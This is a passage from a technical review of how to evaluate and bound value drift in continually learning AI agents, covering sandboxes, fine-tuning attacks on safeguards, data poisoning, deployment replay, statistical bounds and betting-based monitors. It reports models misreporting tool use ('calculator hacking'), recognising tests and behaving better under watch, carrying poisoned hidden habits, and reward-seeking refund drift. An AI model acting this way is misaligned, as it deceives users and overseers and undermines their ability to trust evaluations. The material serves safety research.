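Testers can check for such problems by using several stress levels. Without the filter, an attack with a 5% share over 2,000 inputs also contains 100 hostile inputs, but it produces a drift of 0.045 instead of 0.066, so the number of hostile inputs alone doesn't determine the drift. This comparison doesn't give the correct conversion, though. If a filter starts working at a certain density, the results at all the tested levels can also match each other and still differ from deployment.

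In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues with lists of numbers, the language model's hidden habit of answering in German did not appear when all of the training data was poisoned, so a tester who used the densest possible attack would have missed it.

### The trajectory sandbox

A more direct approach is to let the agent learn in an artificial environment and observe how its values change. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose "trajectory elicitation sandboxes", which run many copies of a learning system through long histories in parallel.

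Each history needs a source of inputs. Evaluators can write the sequence in advance, which lets them compare conditions systematically and try planned attacks. They can also simulate users and surroundings that react to the system's actions, or let the system choose its own next input. Letting the system choose adds a risk, because it may explore differently if it detects that it is being tested.

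After each output, the sandbox provides feedback, which can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection on its work. The system then learns by whatever mechanisms it has. If it uses both a memory store and weight updates, both have to run, since they may affect each other.

The sandbox pauses learning at regular intervals to test the system's capabilities and propensities, which produces a series of behavioural profiles for each history. Evaluators can then estimate how often ordinary use leads to a bad profile, and how much effort an attacker would need to move the system from a good profile to a bad one.

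The histories also provide training data for a predictive monitor. Each example combines the system's state at one moment, the interactions that followed, and the profile that the sandbox measured afterwards. The monitor learns from these examples by ordinary supervised learning, which doesn't require anyone to understand how the state changes internally. Pacchiardi and colleagues want the monitor to give calibrated probabilities and to warn when a history becomes hard to predict or looks like an attack.

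The system in this sandbox learns, which makes it the closest match to the question of long-run drift, but the sandbox is a proposal without results. The nearest precedent that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite is a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within one conversation. Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe fundamental obstacles that could prevent any sandbox from working, such as extreme sensitivity to small differences in the inputs.

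Practical problems come up even in simpler sandboxes. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tests how agents with lasting memories acquire skills, not how their values change. One agent normally consolidates its memories every night, but the researchers had it do so every hour to match the pace of the tasks. The sandbox also blocked an outside service that the agent's memory search looked for. Both changes are reasonable, but a drift test with the same settings would measure a somewhat different learner from the one people use.

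The strength of evidence from a sandbox also depends on the claim it is meant to support. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) rates an inference from sandbox results by its weakest part. In one case, an attack detector was tested on a water-treatment testbed with real controllers. The testbed is well instrumented and well contained, but it doesn't represent another plant's layout or the access an attacker would have there, so the framework rates the inference to another plant as weak. The same objection would apply to inferences about an agent that resisted simulated attackers for a million interactions, if nobody had shown that real attackers behave similarly.

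### How long safeguards last under attack

The most extensive stress tests so far come from research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. To test whether safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them, researchers fine-tune a model on harmful data for as long as their budget allows, then check how it behaves. The model is learning during these tests, since its weights change, but through the attacker's training procedure rather than one a developer has built into a product.

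In 2024, two defences seemed to withstand long attacks. Models treated with RepNoise, which scrambles their internal representations of harmful material, reportedly still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, and reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

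*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that small changes to the attacks overturned both results. The original RepNoise test presented the training examples in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the same attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the worst run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

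They also repeated three attacks on TAR, which was supposed to keep a model's score on questions about biological weapons near 25%, the level of random guessing. In the original test, two of these attacks failed completely and one raised the score to about 45%. With five random seeds each, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score. Replacing the custom training code with a widely used version made the attacks more reliable.

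TAR's weakness resembles the filter example. When fine-tuning began abruptly, the defended model produced enormous gradients in the first few steps, which probably damaged it and made the attack fail. Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate over 100 steps instead of 30 and lowered it later. This gentler attack succeeded consistently. A tester who had only made the original attack more aggressive might have become more confident in the defence.

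In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically for successful attacks. They tested 21 open models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each combination. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and discarded any attack that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by more than a tenth. Every model had a harmfulness score of at least 0.74 under at least one attack.

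They also tuned two defences against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. One of them, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of either defence kept the score below 0.82. A continual learner might well receive 2% harmful data, but for far more than 64 steps, so neither result shows how it would fare.

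#### Removing knowledge before training

Safeguards last longer when developers keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of such material. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

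However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt. An agent could likewise get the missing information from a search tool or a memory store.

O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that 10,000 steps is enough. Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think obtaining good training data would be harder, because the research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

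The computing is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models would cost about $50 if the attacker already had the data. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with protein sequences. Fine-tuning restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model (3 billion parameters).

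The best result of 2026 came from filtering the training data and also suppressing the knowledge it contained. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of them. With the most efficient attack settings they found, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring a model with about a billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

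That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data. The advantage grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model, so larger models might do better. But extrapolating across sizes is risky. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a proportion of their original training, to undo filtering, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models.

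All these filtering experiments measure a model's knowledge, which is a capability. A model can lack the recipe for a pathogen, but hardly the ability to agree to a request. The results of Hossain and colleagues are more relevant to propensities such as refusal, and they are much less encouraging.

A successful attack shows that the agent can reach a bad state, but not how soon ordinary use would take it there. A failed attack shows even less, because the same attack may succeed with a different seed or a gentler start, as happened with TAR and RepNoise.

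### Predicting a shift from the training data

Testers can sometimes predict drift without letting the model learn. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method for traits such as sycophancy, "evil", and a tendency to invent facts. The researchers average the model's internal activations when it shows a trait, and again when it doesn't. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space, called the persona vector. Pushing the activations along this direction makes the model show more of the trait, so the relation is causal.

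To predict what a training set will do, the researchers compare each answer in it with the answer the model would have given by itself:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{training}} - h_i^{\text{own}}\right)\cdot u$$

Here $h_i$ is the model's average activation over the answer to prompt i, u is the persona vector scaled to length 1, and N is the number of examples. A large positive Δ means that the training answers show more of the trait than the model's own answers do, so training on them will probably strengthen the trait. The researchers calculated Δ with the model frozen, then trained the model to check the predictions.

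For a continual learner, this calculation could replace a trial run on each new batch of data. But it predicts only the effect of data that testers already have, and a long-run forecast also depends on data nobody has seen yet. An attacker could also look for examples with only a small projection onto the vector. The lists of numbers that taught a model to answer in German contained no German.

The vector may become less accurate as the model drifts. Researchers normally extract it while the model is in its usual role of helpful assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the same trait has a different internal representation when a prompt gives the model another persona, so probes vary in how well they work. That experiment changed the prompt, not the weights, so it doesn't prove that probes fail after training. It is still a reason to re-extract the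 vectors from each snapshot instead of relying on those from release.

Later work has extended the method's scope and purpose. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) lists 53 traits for auditing open models. Anthropic has described an "Assistant Axis", a direction linked to helpful, professional behaviour, which a monitor can use to track whether a model is leaving its usual role.

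### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A model that behaves well in 1,000 test conversations may still misbehave in one of the next million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting such failures before any have occurred. It works because a query can have a small chance, p, of producing a harmful answer even if every answer so far has been harmless. Testers can estimate p by asking the same query many times, or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

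Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p. Jones and colleagues convert p to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

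Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of $10^{-4}$, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the line implies that it will shrink by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is about $10^{-1.7}$, or 2%. Extending a straight line through the exponents themselves would give 10%.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

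A factor of ten is a large error, but the method extrapolates a hundred times beyond its sample, which few drift forecasts can do. This works because the model is frozen and the later queries come from the same source as the earlier ones. The simulated attackers also didn't adapt to the model's answers.

The method could still help with one part of the drift problem, estimating the probability that a single event will change an agent's values, as the refund request did for the customer-service agent of Shao and colleagues. Testers could take a snapshot of the agent, estimate how likely each of many ordinary messages is to make it store a harmful lesson, and extrapolate from the highest probabilities. They would have to repeat this as the agent learned, because each lesson could make the next one more likely.

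### Replaying real conversations

A developer can test a new model on real queries instead of invented ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company now does this before release. OpenAI takes recent conversations that users have allowed it to use, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. An AI grader counts how often the new replies show each kind of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on real traffic and compares the results.

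The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before seeing the outcomes. The median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the simulation with a tougher baseline, the assumption that nothing will change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline in only 11 of 20 categories and wasn't better overall. But it beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation is therefore most useful when behaviour shifts, which is also when a forecast matters most.

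The worst forecasting error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the simulated and the real software around the model. Without these differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

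The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it tests a frozen model on one reply at a time. In a longer simulation, the recorded conversation would stop fitting once the new model wrote something different, because the user's next message answers the old reply. With a learning agent, the different reply would also change what the agent stores. Testers would then have to simulate both the user and the learning, as in a trajectory sandbox, and errors could accumulate.

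Rates of misbehaviour in live traffic often varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive models, even though the model's weights presumably stayed the same. Changes in what users asked and OpenAI's updates to the system prompt may each explain part of this variation. A rising rate in live traffic is therefore poor evidence that an agent's values have changed, unless a snapshot of the agent also does worse on a fixed set of probes.

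### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better during the test. Williams and colleagues showed conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copies labelled 99% to 100% of the conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployments. The difference seems to come from obvious cues in the traditional tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a particular file name.

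A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also looked for reasoning about oversight in the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering. They found it in 62% of conversations from tests for scheming and 76% of those from tests for cheating on tasks, but in only 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated deployments. This method catches only reasoning that the model writes down, so the true rates may be higher.

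Stress tests are especially prone to this problem, because an agent that suddenly meets ten times as many attackers as usual has good reason to suspect a test. If it then becomes more careful about what it learns, the test will underestimate the drift a slow attack would cause. Replayed conversations look natural but contain attacks only at the ordinary rate. A compromise would be to insert a few hostile messages into long stretches of real conversation, but this would lose most of the acceleration.

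The agent's ability to recognise tests can also change as it learns, and this can reverse the apparent direction of drift. Suppose an agent complies with 1% of harmful requests when it recognises a test. At an early snapshot, it complies with 5% in real use or when it fails to recognise a test, and it recognises half of the probes, so testers measure a compliance rate of 3%. At a later snapshot, the 5% has risen to 20%, but the agent now recognises 95% of the probes. The measured rate falls to just under 2%, even though compliance with harmful requests in real use has quadrupled.

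At every snapshot, testers can measure how well the agent recognizes tests alongside its drift score. If recognition has risen, a flat or falling drift score is no longer good evidence of stability. Testers can also compare drift scores on traditional probes and replayed conversations, since a growing gap would suggest that the agent has learned to behave differently in tests.

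## Why a clean short record proves little about a long run

Suppose testers follow an agent through thousands of interactions without seeing a failure, and the agent can't tell tests from real use. Even if the agent never learns, that record supports only a modest claim about the next million interactions, and it supports less if the agent does learn.

### A system that never changes

Take a frozen system that fails with the same probability p at every interaction, independently of the others. The chance of N clean interactions in a row is $(1-p)^N$. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%, which leaves

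$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

After 10,000 clean interactions, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or about 300 failures in a million.

A developer may prefer to know the chance of no failures at all. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for software that controls aircraft or industrial plants. If the failure rate is constant and the tester starts with no opinion about it, then after t clean interactions the chance of another h clean ones is

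$$P(\text{no failure in the next } h) = \frac{t}{t+h}.$$

A clean period gives even odds of another clean period of the same length. After 10,000 clean interactions, the chance that the next million will also be clean is about 1%. To be 99% sure of a clean million, testers would first need 99 million clean interactions.

Developers usually have reasons to trust their product before testing it, so starting with no opinion may seem too pessimistic. If they count those reasons, though, their confidence in a long run has to come mostly from them rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a tester who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, and can test for only a thousand, must be nearly that confident before testing begins. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, reaches a similar conclusion about self-driving cars.

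A good track record with earlier products is limited evidence that the next one will succeed. If all n previous products succeeded, a tester with no other information should give the next one an (n+1)/(n+2) chance of success. After nine safe models, the tenth would still have a 1 in 11 chance of being unsafe, even assuming it resembles the others.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows how long testing takes when failures must be extremely rare. If an aircraft's software may fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights, its average time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure.

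Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft because simulated users can talk to thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli concede that testing is feasible for a system that receives few inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. In their example, testing time falls to about 1.3 years if the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. So with enough budget, a developer can often run as many tests as the 3/N rule requires for a frozen assistant.

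In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the exact form of the 3/N rule to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive in real traffic to demonstrate their safety. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate of self-driving cars was no higher, 100 cars would have to drive day and night for about 12.5 years, covering 275 million miles without a death. Showing that they were 20% safer than human drivers would take the same 100 cars about 500 years and 11 billion miles.

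Ten years later, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. It reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies that its own cars were in about 185. That is enough data to compare injuries, but at the 2013 death rate there would be only about three deaths over that distance, too few for a precise comparison. Waymo's software has presumably also changed over those miles, so the record may cover a series of different drivers rather than one.

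### When the trials stop being alike

All these calculations assume that each interaction is representative of the others. That assumption fails here because learning changes the agent between interaction 300 and interaction 30,000.

Suppose an agent's chance of failing in any one interaction starts at one in a million and doubles every 2,000 interactions. It has a 91% chance of completing its first 10,000 interactions without a failure. If it did, testers would conclude that its failure rate was at most 3 in 10,000. They would be right about the agent they had tested, whose rate had never gone above about 3 in 100,000. But by interaction 30,000, the agent would be failing about once in every 30 interactions.

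Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with bug fixes. A fix can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much less reliable the program might become. They see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time again. An agent that updates itself after every conversation makes an untested change each time.

Butler and Finelli say in a footnote that if the failure rate changes over time, testers would have to estimate it separately for every moment of interest, each time putting the system into a random state that it might be in at that moment. They consider this unrealistic, since the problem is already intractable when the rate is constant. For an assistant, it would mean testing copies with half a million interactions behind them, which don't exist when it is released.

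### A bound for small, fair steps

A different assumption can replace the one that trials are alike. Suppose that no interaction can change the drift score D by more than c, and that the average change is zero whatever has happened before. The steps may still depend on the past. The agent might, for instance, take larger steps when it is confused. If D starts at zero, the chance of reaching the tolerance limit L within H interactions is at most

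$$P(T \le H) \le \exp\left(-\frac{L^2}{2Hc^2}\right).$$

The proof turns drift into a gambler's fortune. For any positive number λ, define

$$M_t = \exp\left(\lambda D_t - \frac{\lambda^2 c^2 t}{2}\right).$$

M starts at 1, and the second term in the exponent is large enough that M doesn't grow on average. M therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar in a casino where no game favours the player. The gambler's chance of ever holding K dollars is at most 1 in K. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped at K dollars would end up with more than one dollar on average, which can't happen when no game favours the player.

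If drift reaches L at any time up to H, M is then at least $\exp(\lambda L - \lambda^2c^2H/2)$. The chance of this is at most one divided by that amount, and choosing $\lambda = L/(Hc^2)$ gives the smallest bound. Howard (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, unifies many classical inequalities in this way. ("Supermartingale" is the technical name for a process that doesn't grow on average.)

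With c = 0.01 and L = 1, the chance of crossing is at most 0.7% within 1,000 interactions, 61% within 10,000, and 99.5% within a million. The last bound offers almost no assurance. A random walk with steps of typical size 0.01 has a 32% chance of crossing within 10,000 steps, about half the 61% bound. The bound weakens over longer runs mainly because many small random steps can add up to a large change.

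An attacker who controls the direction of every step needs only L/c = 100 interactions, because the steps no longer average zero. If the attacker controls each interaction with probability v and the others still average zero, the push is at most vc per step, and the bound becomes

$$P(T \le H) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(L - vcH)^2}{2Hc^2}\right) \quad \text{for } vcH < L.$$

The table shows the result for c = 0.01 and L = 1.

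| Interactions (H) | No attacker | Attacker's share 1% | Attacker's share 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 29% |
| 2,000 | 8% | 20% | No guarantee |
| 5,000 | 37% | 78% | No guarantee |
| 10,000 | 61% | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The bound holds even if the attacker adapts freely, because the proof depends only on the average step given the past. But any fixed share, however small, eventually makes the bound fail.

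A short record can't establish the assumptions either. If none of 10,000 observed steps was larger than c, the 3/N rule still allows larger steps in 3 out of 10,000 interactions, and one of those might be enough to cross the limit. The average step is just as hard to establish. After 10,000 steps of typical size 0.01, testers could easily miss a steady push of 0.0001 per step, which over the next million interactions would move the agent 100 times as far as the limit. Developers therefore have to build the limit c on step size into the learning rule, and they need some reason besides the record to believe that nothing pushes the agent steadily in one direction.

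### Sensitivity to small differences

Pacchiardi and colleagues, who proposed the trajectory sandboxes, describe two properties of learning systems that could make sandbox results misleading.

One reason is chaos, in which tiny differences between two systems grow exponentially. Suppose an agent's state is a single number x between 0 and 1, and the agent misbehaves when x is above 0.9. Each interaction doubles x and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, and 0.6 becomes 0.2. The table shows x for two copies that start one part in a million apart.

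| Interactions | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 15 | 0.400 | 0.433 |
| 18 | 0.200 | 0.462 |
| 19 | 0.400 | 0.924 |

Copy A never goes above 0.8, however long it runs, but copy B misbehaves at interaction 19. A tester who measured the starting state a thousand times more precisely could forecast only about ten interactions further, because the gap doubles with each interaction and so grows about a thousandfold in ten. Knowing the update rule exactly doesn't remove this limit. Weather forecasters have the same problem, since they understand the equations well but can't measure every detail of the atmosphere.

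Pacchiardi and colleagues think learning agents might amplify small differences at every level where learning accumulates, including conversations, memory stores and weights. Random variation in the agent's answers wouldn't prevent this, because random systems can amplify small differences too. The agent's users could either steady the process or make it more erratic. Researchers have found chaos even in very simple systems that learn from rewards.

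Long-run frequencies can still be predictable in a chaotic system. For nearly every starting value in the example, x spends about 10% of its time above 0.9 in the long run, so a forecaster can predict how often an agent will misbehave without knowing when. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that some random systems also settle into long-run statistics that don't depend on where they started. But these statistics don't show what will happen by a particular horizon.

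### Several resting states

The other property is that the system has several **attractors**, which are states it moves towards once it gets close enough. A clean record may describe only the attractor where the agent began.

Suppose that the drift score has resting levels at 0 and 1, with a boundary halfway between them. Each interaction takes D a tenth of the way towards the resting level on its side, and the input adds a push $u_t$:

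$$D_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 0.9\,D_t + u_t & \text{if } D_t < 0.5\\ 0.9\,D_t + 0.1 + u_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If ordinary inputs push by at most 0.04 in either direction, an agent that starts at zero can never get past 0.4. Testers could run it through a billion ordinary interactions and see only small movements around zero. They might fit a mean-reverting model, find that it described the data very well, and conclude that the agent always recovers.

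An attacker who can push by 0.06, 50% more than an ordinary user, moves the agent across the boundary in 18 interactions. If the attacker then leaves, D keeps rising on its own and passes 0.95 within another 22 interactions. Ordinary users' pushes can't bring it back below the boundary.

A memory store could produce this pattern. The memories an agent has already stored affect which ones it retrieves, and those affect what it does and stores next. User feedback can strengthen the effect if people reward the behaviour the agent has settled into. But random variation might help an agent escape a weak attractor.

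Shao and colleagues studied a customer-service agent that learned that refunds earned high ratings. Learning this may have moved the agent to a different attractor, but they didn't test whether it would have returned to its earlier behavior if customers had stopped rewarding refunds.

### What good runs can and can't exclude

Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that bad states and chaos are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. A single history that settles into a bad state proves that such a state exists, and a single pair of nearly identical histories that diverge is evidence of chaos. To rule out both, testers would have to establish something about every state the agent could reach. However many good histories they collect, a rare sequence of inputs might still produce a different outcome.

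Two copies of a language model can drift apart by chance because their output is partly random. To show that a small difference in the input caused the divergence, testers would need to repeat both runs with the same random numbers.

Testers can still learn about ordinary use from good runs. The 3/N rule fails for single interactions because learning makes them unlike one another, but it works when each trial is a whole history. Suppose testers start 300 copies from the released version, give each one independent simulated users, and follow all of them to the horizon H. If none crosses the tolerance limit, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of such histories would. This bound holds however much learning, chaos or feedback occurs, because each trial includes those effects.

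The drawback is that every history has to be as long as the horizon, H. If H is a million interactions, the test takes 300 million. If a million customers each have their own copy, 1% of those copies is still 10,000 bad agents. The result also covers only users like the simulated ones. In the example with two resting levels, no ordinary history crosses the boundary, but an attacker can push the agent across it with only 18 messages.

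Pacchiardi and colleagues respond to the objection that no general-purpose learner can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. They accept that this may be true, but argue that the frequency and severity of these problems in a given system are empirical questions. They want evaluators to start testing today's agents over long histories, and developers to favour learning rules that avoid the problems, for example by making small differences shrink over time.

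This reply holds for forecasts. If a thousand varied histories showed no sign of either problem, a developer could reasonably expect most ordinary users to be safe. But sampling can't guarantee safety against an attacker, who can look for precisely the inputs that the sample missed, so a guarantee has to be based on the learning rule.

### What the NIST proof shows

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can be robust against every hostile prompt. The proof, by NIST senior scientist Apostol Vassilev, appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026). It adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics.

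A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. Vassilev proves that for any checker, some true statement about the prompts a policy forbids has no proof the checker will accept.

We can construct one by picking a large number n and considering the statement "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n". This is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of length n or less. A program could search through all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of one of these statements, and then print that prompt. The program has to contain n, but n has only about log n digits, so for large n the program is much shorter than n. If the search succeeded, the program would print a prompt that only programs longer than n can print, which is a contradiction. The search therefore never succeeds, even though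 many of the statements are true.

Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will get past any policy, which goes further than the argument supports. The unprovable statement is about how complex a prompt is, not about whether it is harmful or whether a filter would let it through. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop all the hostile ones, although it would be useless. For useful filters the conclusion is very plausible, but mostly because people have broken them so often.

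A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so an enormous lookup table could in principle classify all of them, but in practice there are far too many to test.

The proof assumes a fixed set of guardrails and has no variable for time, learning or drift, so it can't show that an agent's values will drift, or how fast. It also doesn't estimate how many dangerous prompts exist or how long an attacker would need to find one, and Vassilev stresses that it doesn't show how to construct them. Defence is still worthwhile, and NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

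*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no algorithm can certify in advance, for every possible self-modifying system, that a safety property will survive the system's next modification. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given non-trivial behaviour. The paper also proves that any checking scheme of a certain limited kind will approve every step of some sequence of modifications even though the property keeps failing.

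These results apply to unrestricted systems. They don't rule out a proof for a particular learning rule, and such proofs exist. For example, the expected drift of a running average has a calculable upper bound when a small share of the data is hostile. The paper describes the problem as a trade-off between safety that an algorithm can certify and the system's freedom to modify itself.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

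If testers can't predict drift, they can try to detect it soon after it starts. Testing each new snapshot against the released version, and raising an alarm whenever the difference is statistically significant, will almost certainly produce a false alarm over a long enough period. This is because a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm carries that chance every time it is run.

*Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in AI systems graded by other AI systems, where a change in scores may come from either the system or its grader. When nothing had drifted, a standard test repeated after every observation raised false alarms in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. When there was a real change, some of the test's apparent detections came before the change. A carefully calibrated older sequential method controlled false alarms but missed a subtle drift towards leniency. A test based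 on betting controlled false alarms without any calibration data and detected every type of drift in the experiment, within the limits of its supply of reference examples.

The betting test uses the casino argument. Suppose the released version complies with 1% of harmful requests, and testers want to know if the rate has risen to 6%. They start with an imaginary dollar and give a frozen copy of the agent randomly chosen requests one at a time. Each time the copy complies, they multiply their money by 6, the ratio of 6% to 1%. Each time it refuses, they multiply it by 94/99, or about 0.95, the ratio of the refusal rates.

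If the true rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is

$$0.01 \times 6 + 0.99 \times \frac{94}{99} = 1,$$

so the game is fair and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. Testers can therefore look after every request, for years, and raise an alarm as soon as they have 20 dollars. If the rate really is 6%, their money grows and the alarm comes after roughly 60 requests on average. A bet designed to detect a rise to only 1.6% would need about 2,000.

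This test suits a learning agent because it doesn't require the trials to be alike. Even if the rate varies between snapshots, the limit on false alarms holds as long as the rate conditional on the past never exceeds 1%. But testers need to know the released version's rate accurately. If it was really 1.5% from the start, the game favours the player and false alarms become more likely.

They also have to choose their bets well. Someone betting on a rise to 6% will lose money if the rate has risen only to 1.6%, and will probably never notice the change. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) adjusts the bets as results come in, using only past data so that the game stays fair. For scores $X_i$ that span a range of 1 and average at most zero when there is no drift, the money after t rounds is

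$$E_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \exp\left(\lambda_i X_i - \frac{\lambda_i^2}{8}\right).$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet in round i. Testers raise an alarm when $E_t$ reaches 1/δ, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to δ.

A long quiet period makes the simple version of the test slow to react. After 1,000 requests at the original 1% rate, the imaginary dollar has typically shrunk to almost nothing. If the rate then rises to 6%, the test takes about 630 requests to trigger the alarm instead of 60. An attacker who waits benefits from this delay. One remedy is to divide the dollar into 1,000 equal stakes and start a new bet with one of them at regular intervals. Each stake must grow 20,000-fold to trigger the alarm by itself, but growth is exponential, so a bet that starts when the rate rises needs only about 180 requests.

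A betting test limits false alarms and, if drift is large and lasts long enough, detects it after a delay that testers can estimate. It doesn't estimate the probability that the agent will reach the tolerance limit by the horizon. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that nothing has changed, and a sudden jump can do its damage before the test's winnings have grown enough to trigger an alarm.

Developers can also check a forecast by betting against it. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes monitors that bet against a model of a system's behavior, where the model gives ranges for the probabilities instead of exact values. The paper proves that, for a broad class of such models and any monitor with a given limit on false alarms, some betting monitor has the same limit and never raises the alarm later. A developer who expects an agent's drift to level off could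 therefore bet against that expectation from the first day. An alarm would be a reason to stop relying on the forecast, possibly well before the drift reaches the tolerance limit.

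## Limits on learning that make a long-run bound possible

Alarms only detect drift that has already begun. A developer can also restrict the learning itself, so that the agent's values can't move far however long it runs. To bound long-run drift, the developer then has to work out only how far the values can move over a short run, such as the next 50 interactions.

Several of the bounds below depend on e, the most that a single interaction can add to the drift score D. In the examples, e is 0.01 and the tolerance limit L is 1. Nobody knows e for a language model. It may be close to the whole range of the score, since a single refund request changed the habits of a customer-service agent.

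### Resetting the learner

If each interaction can shift the agent's values by at most e, and the operator restores the released version every N interactions, drift can't exceed N × e. With e = 0.01 and N = 50, the limit is 0.5, no matter how many interactions there are or what the attacker does.

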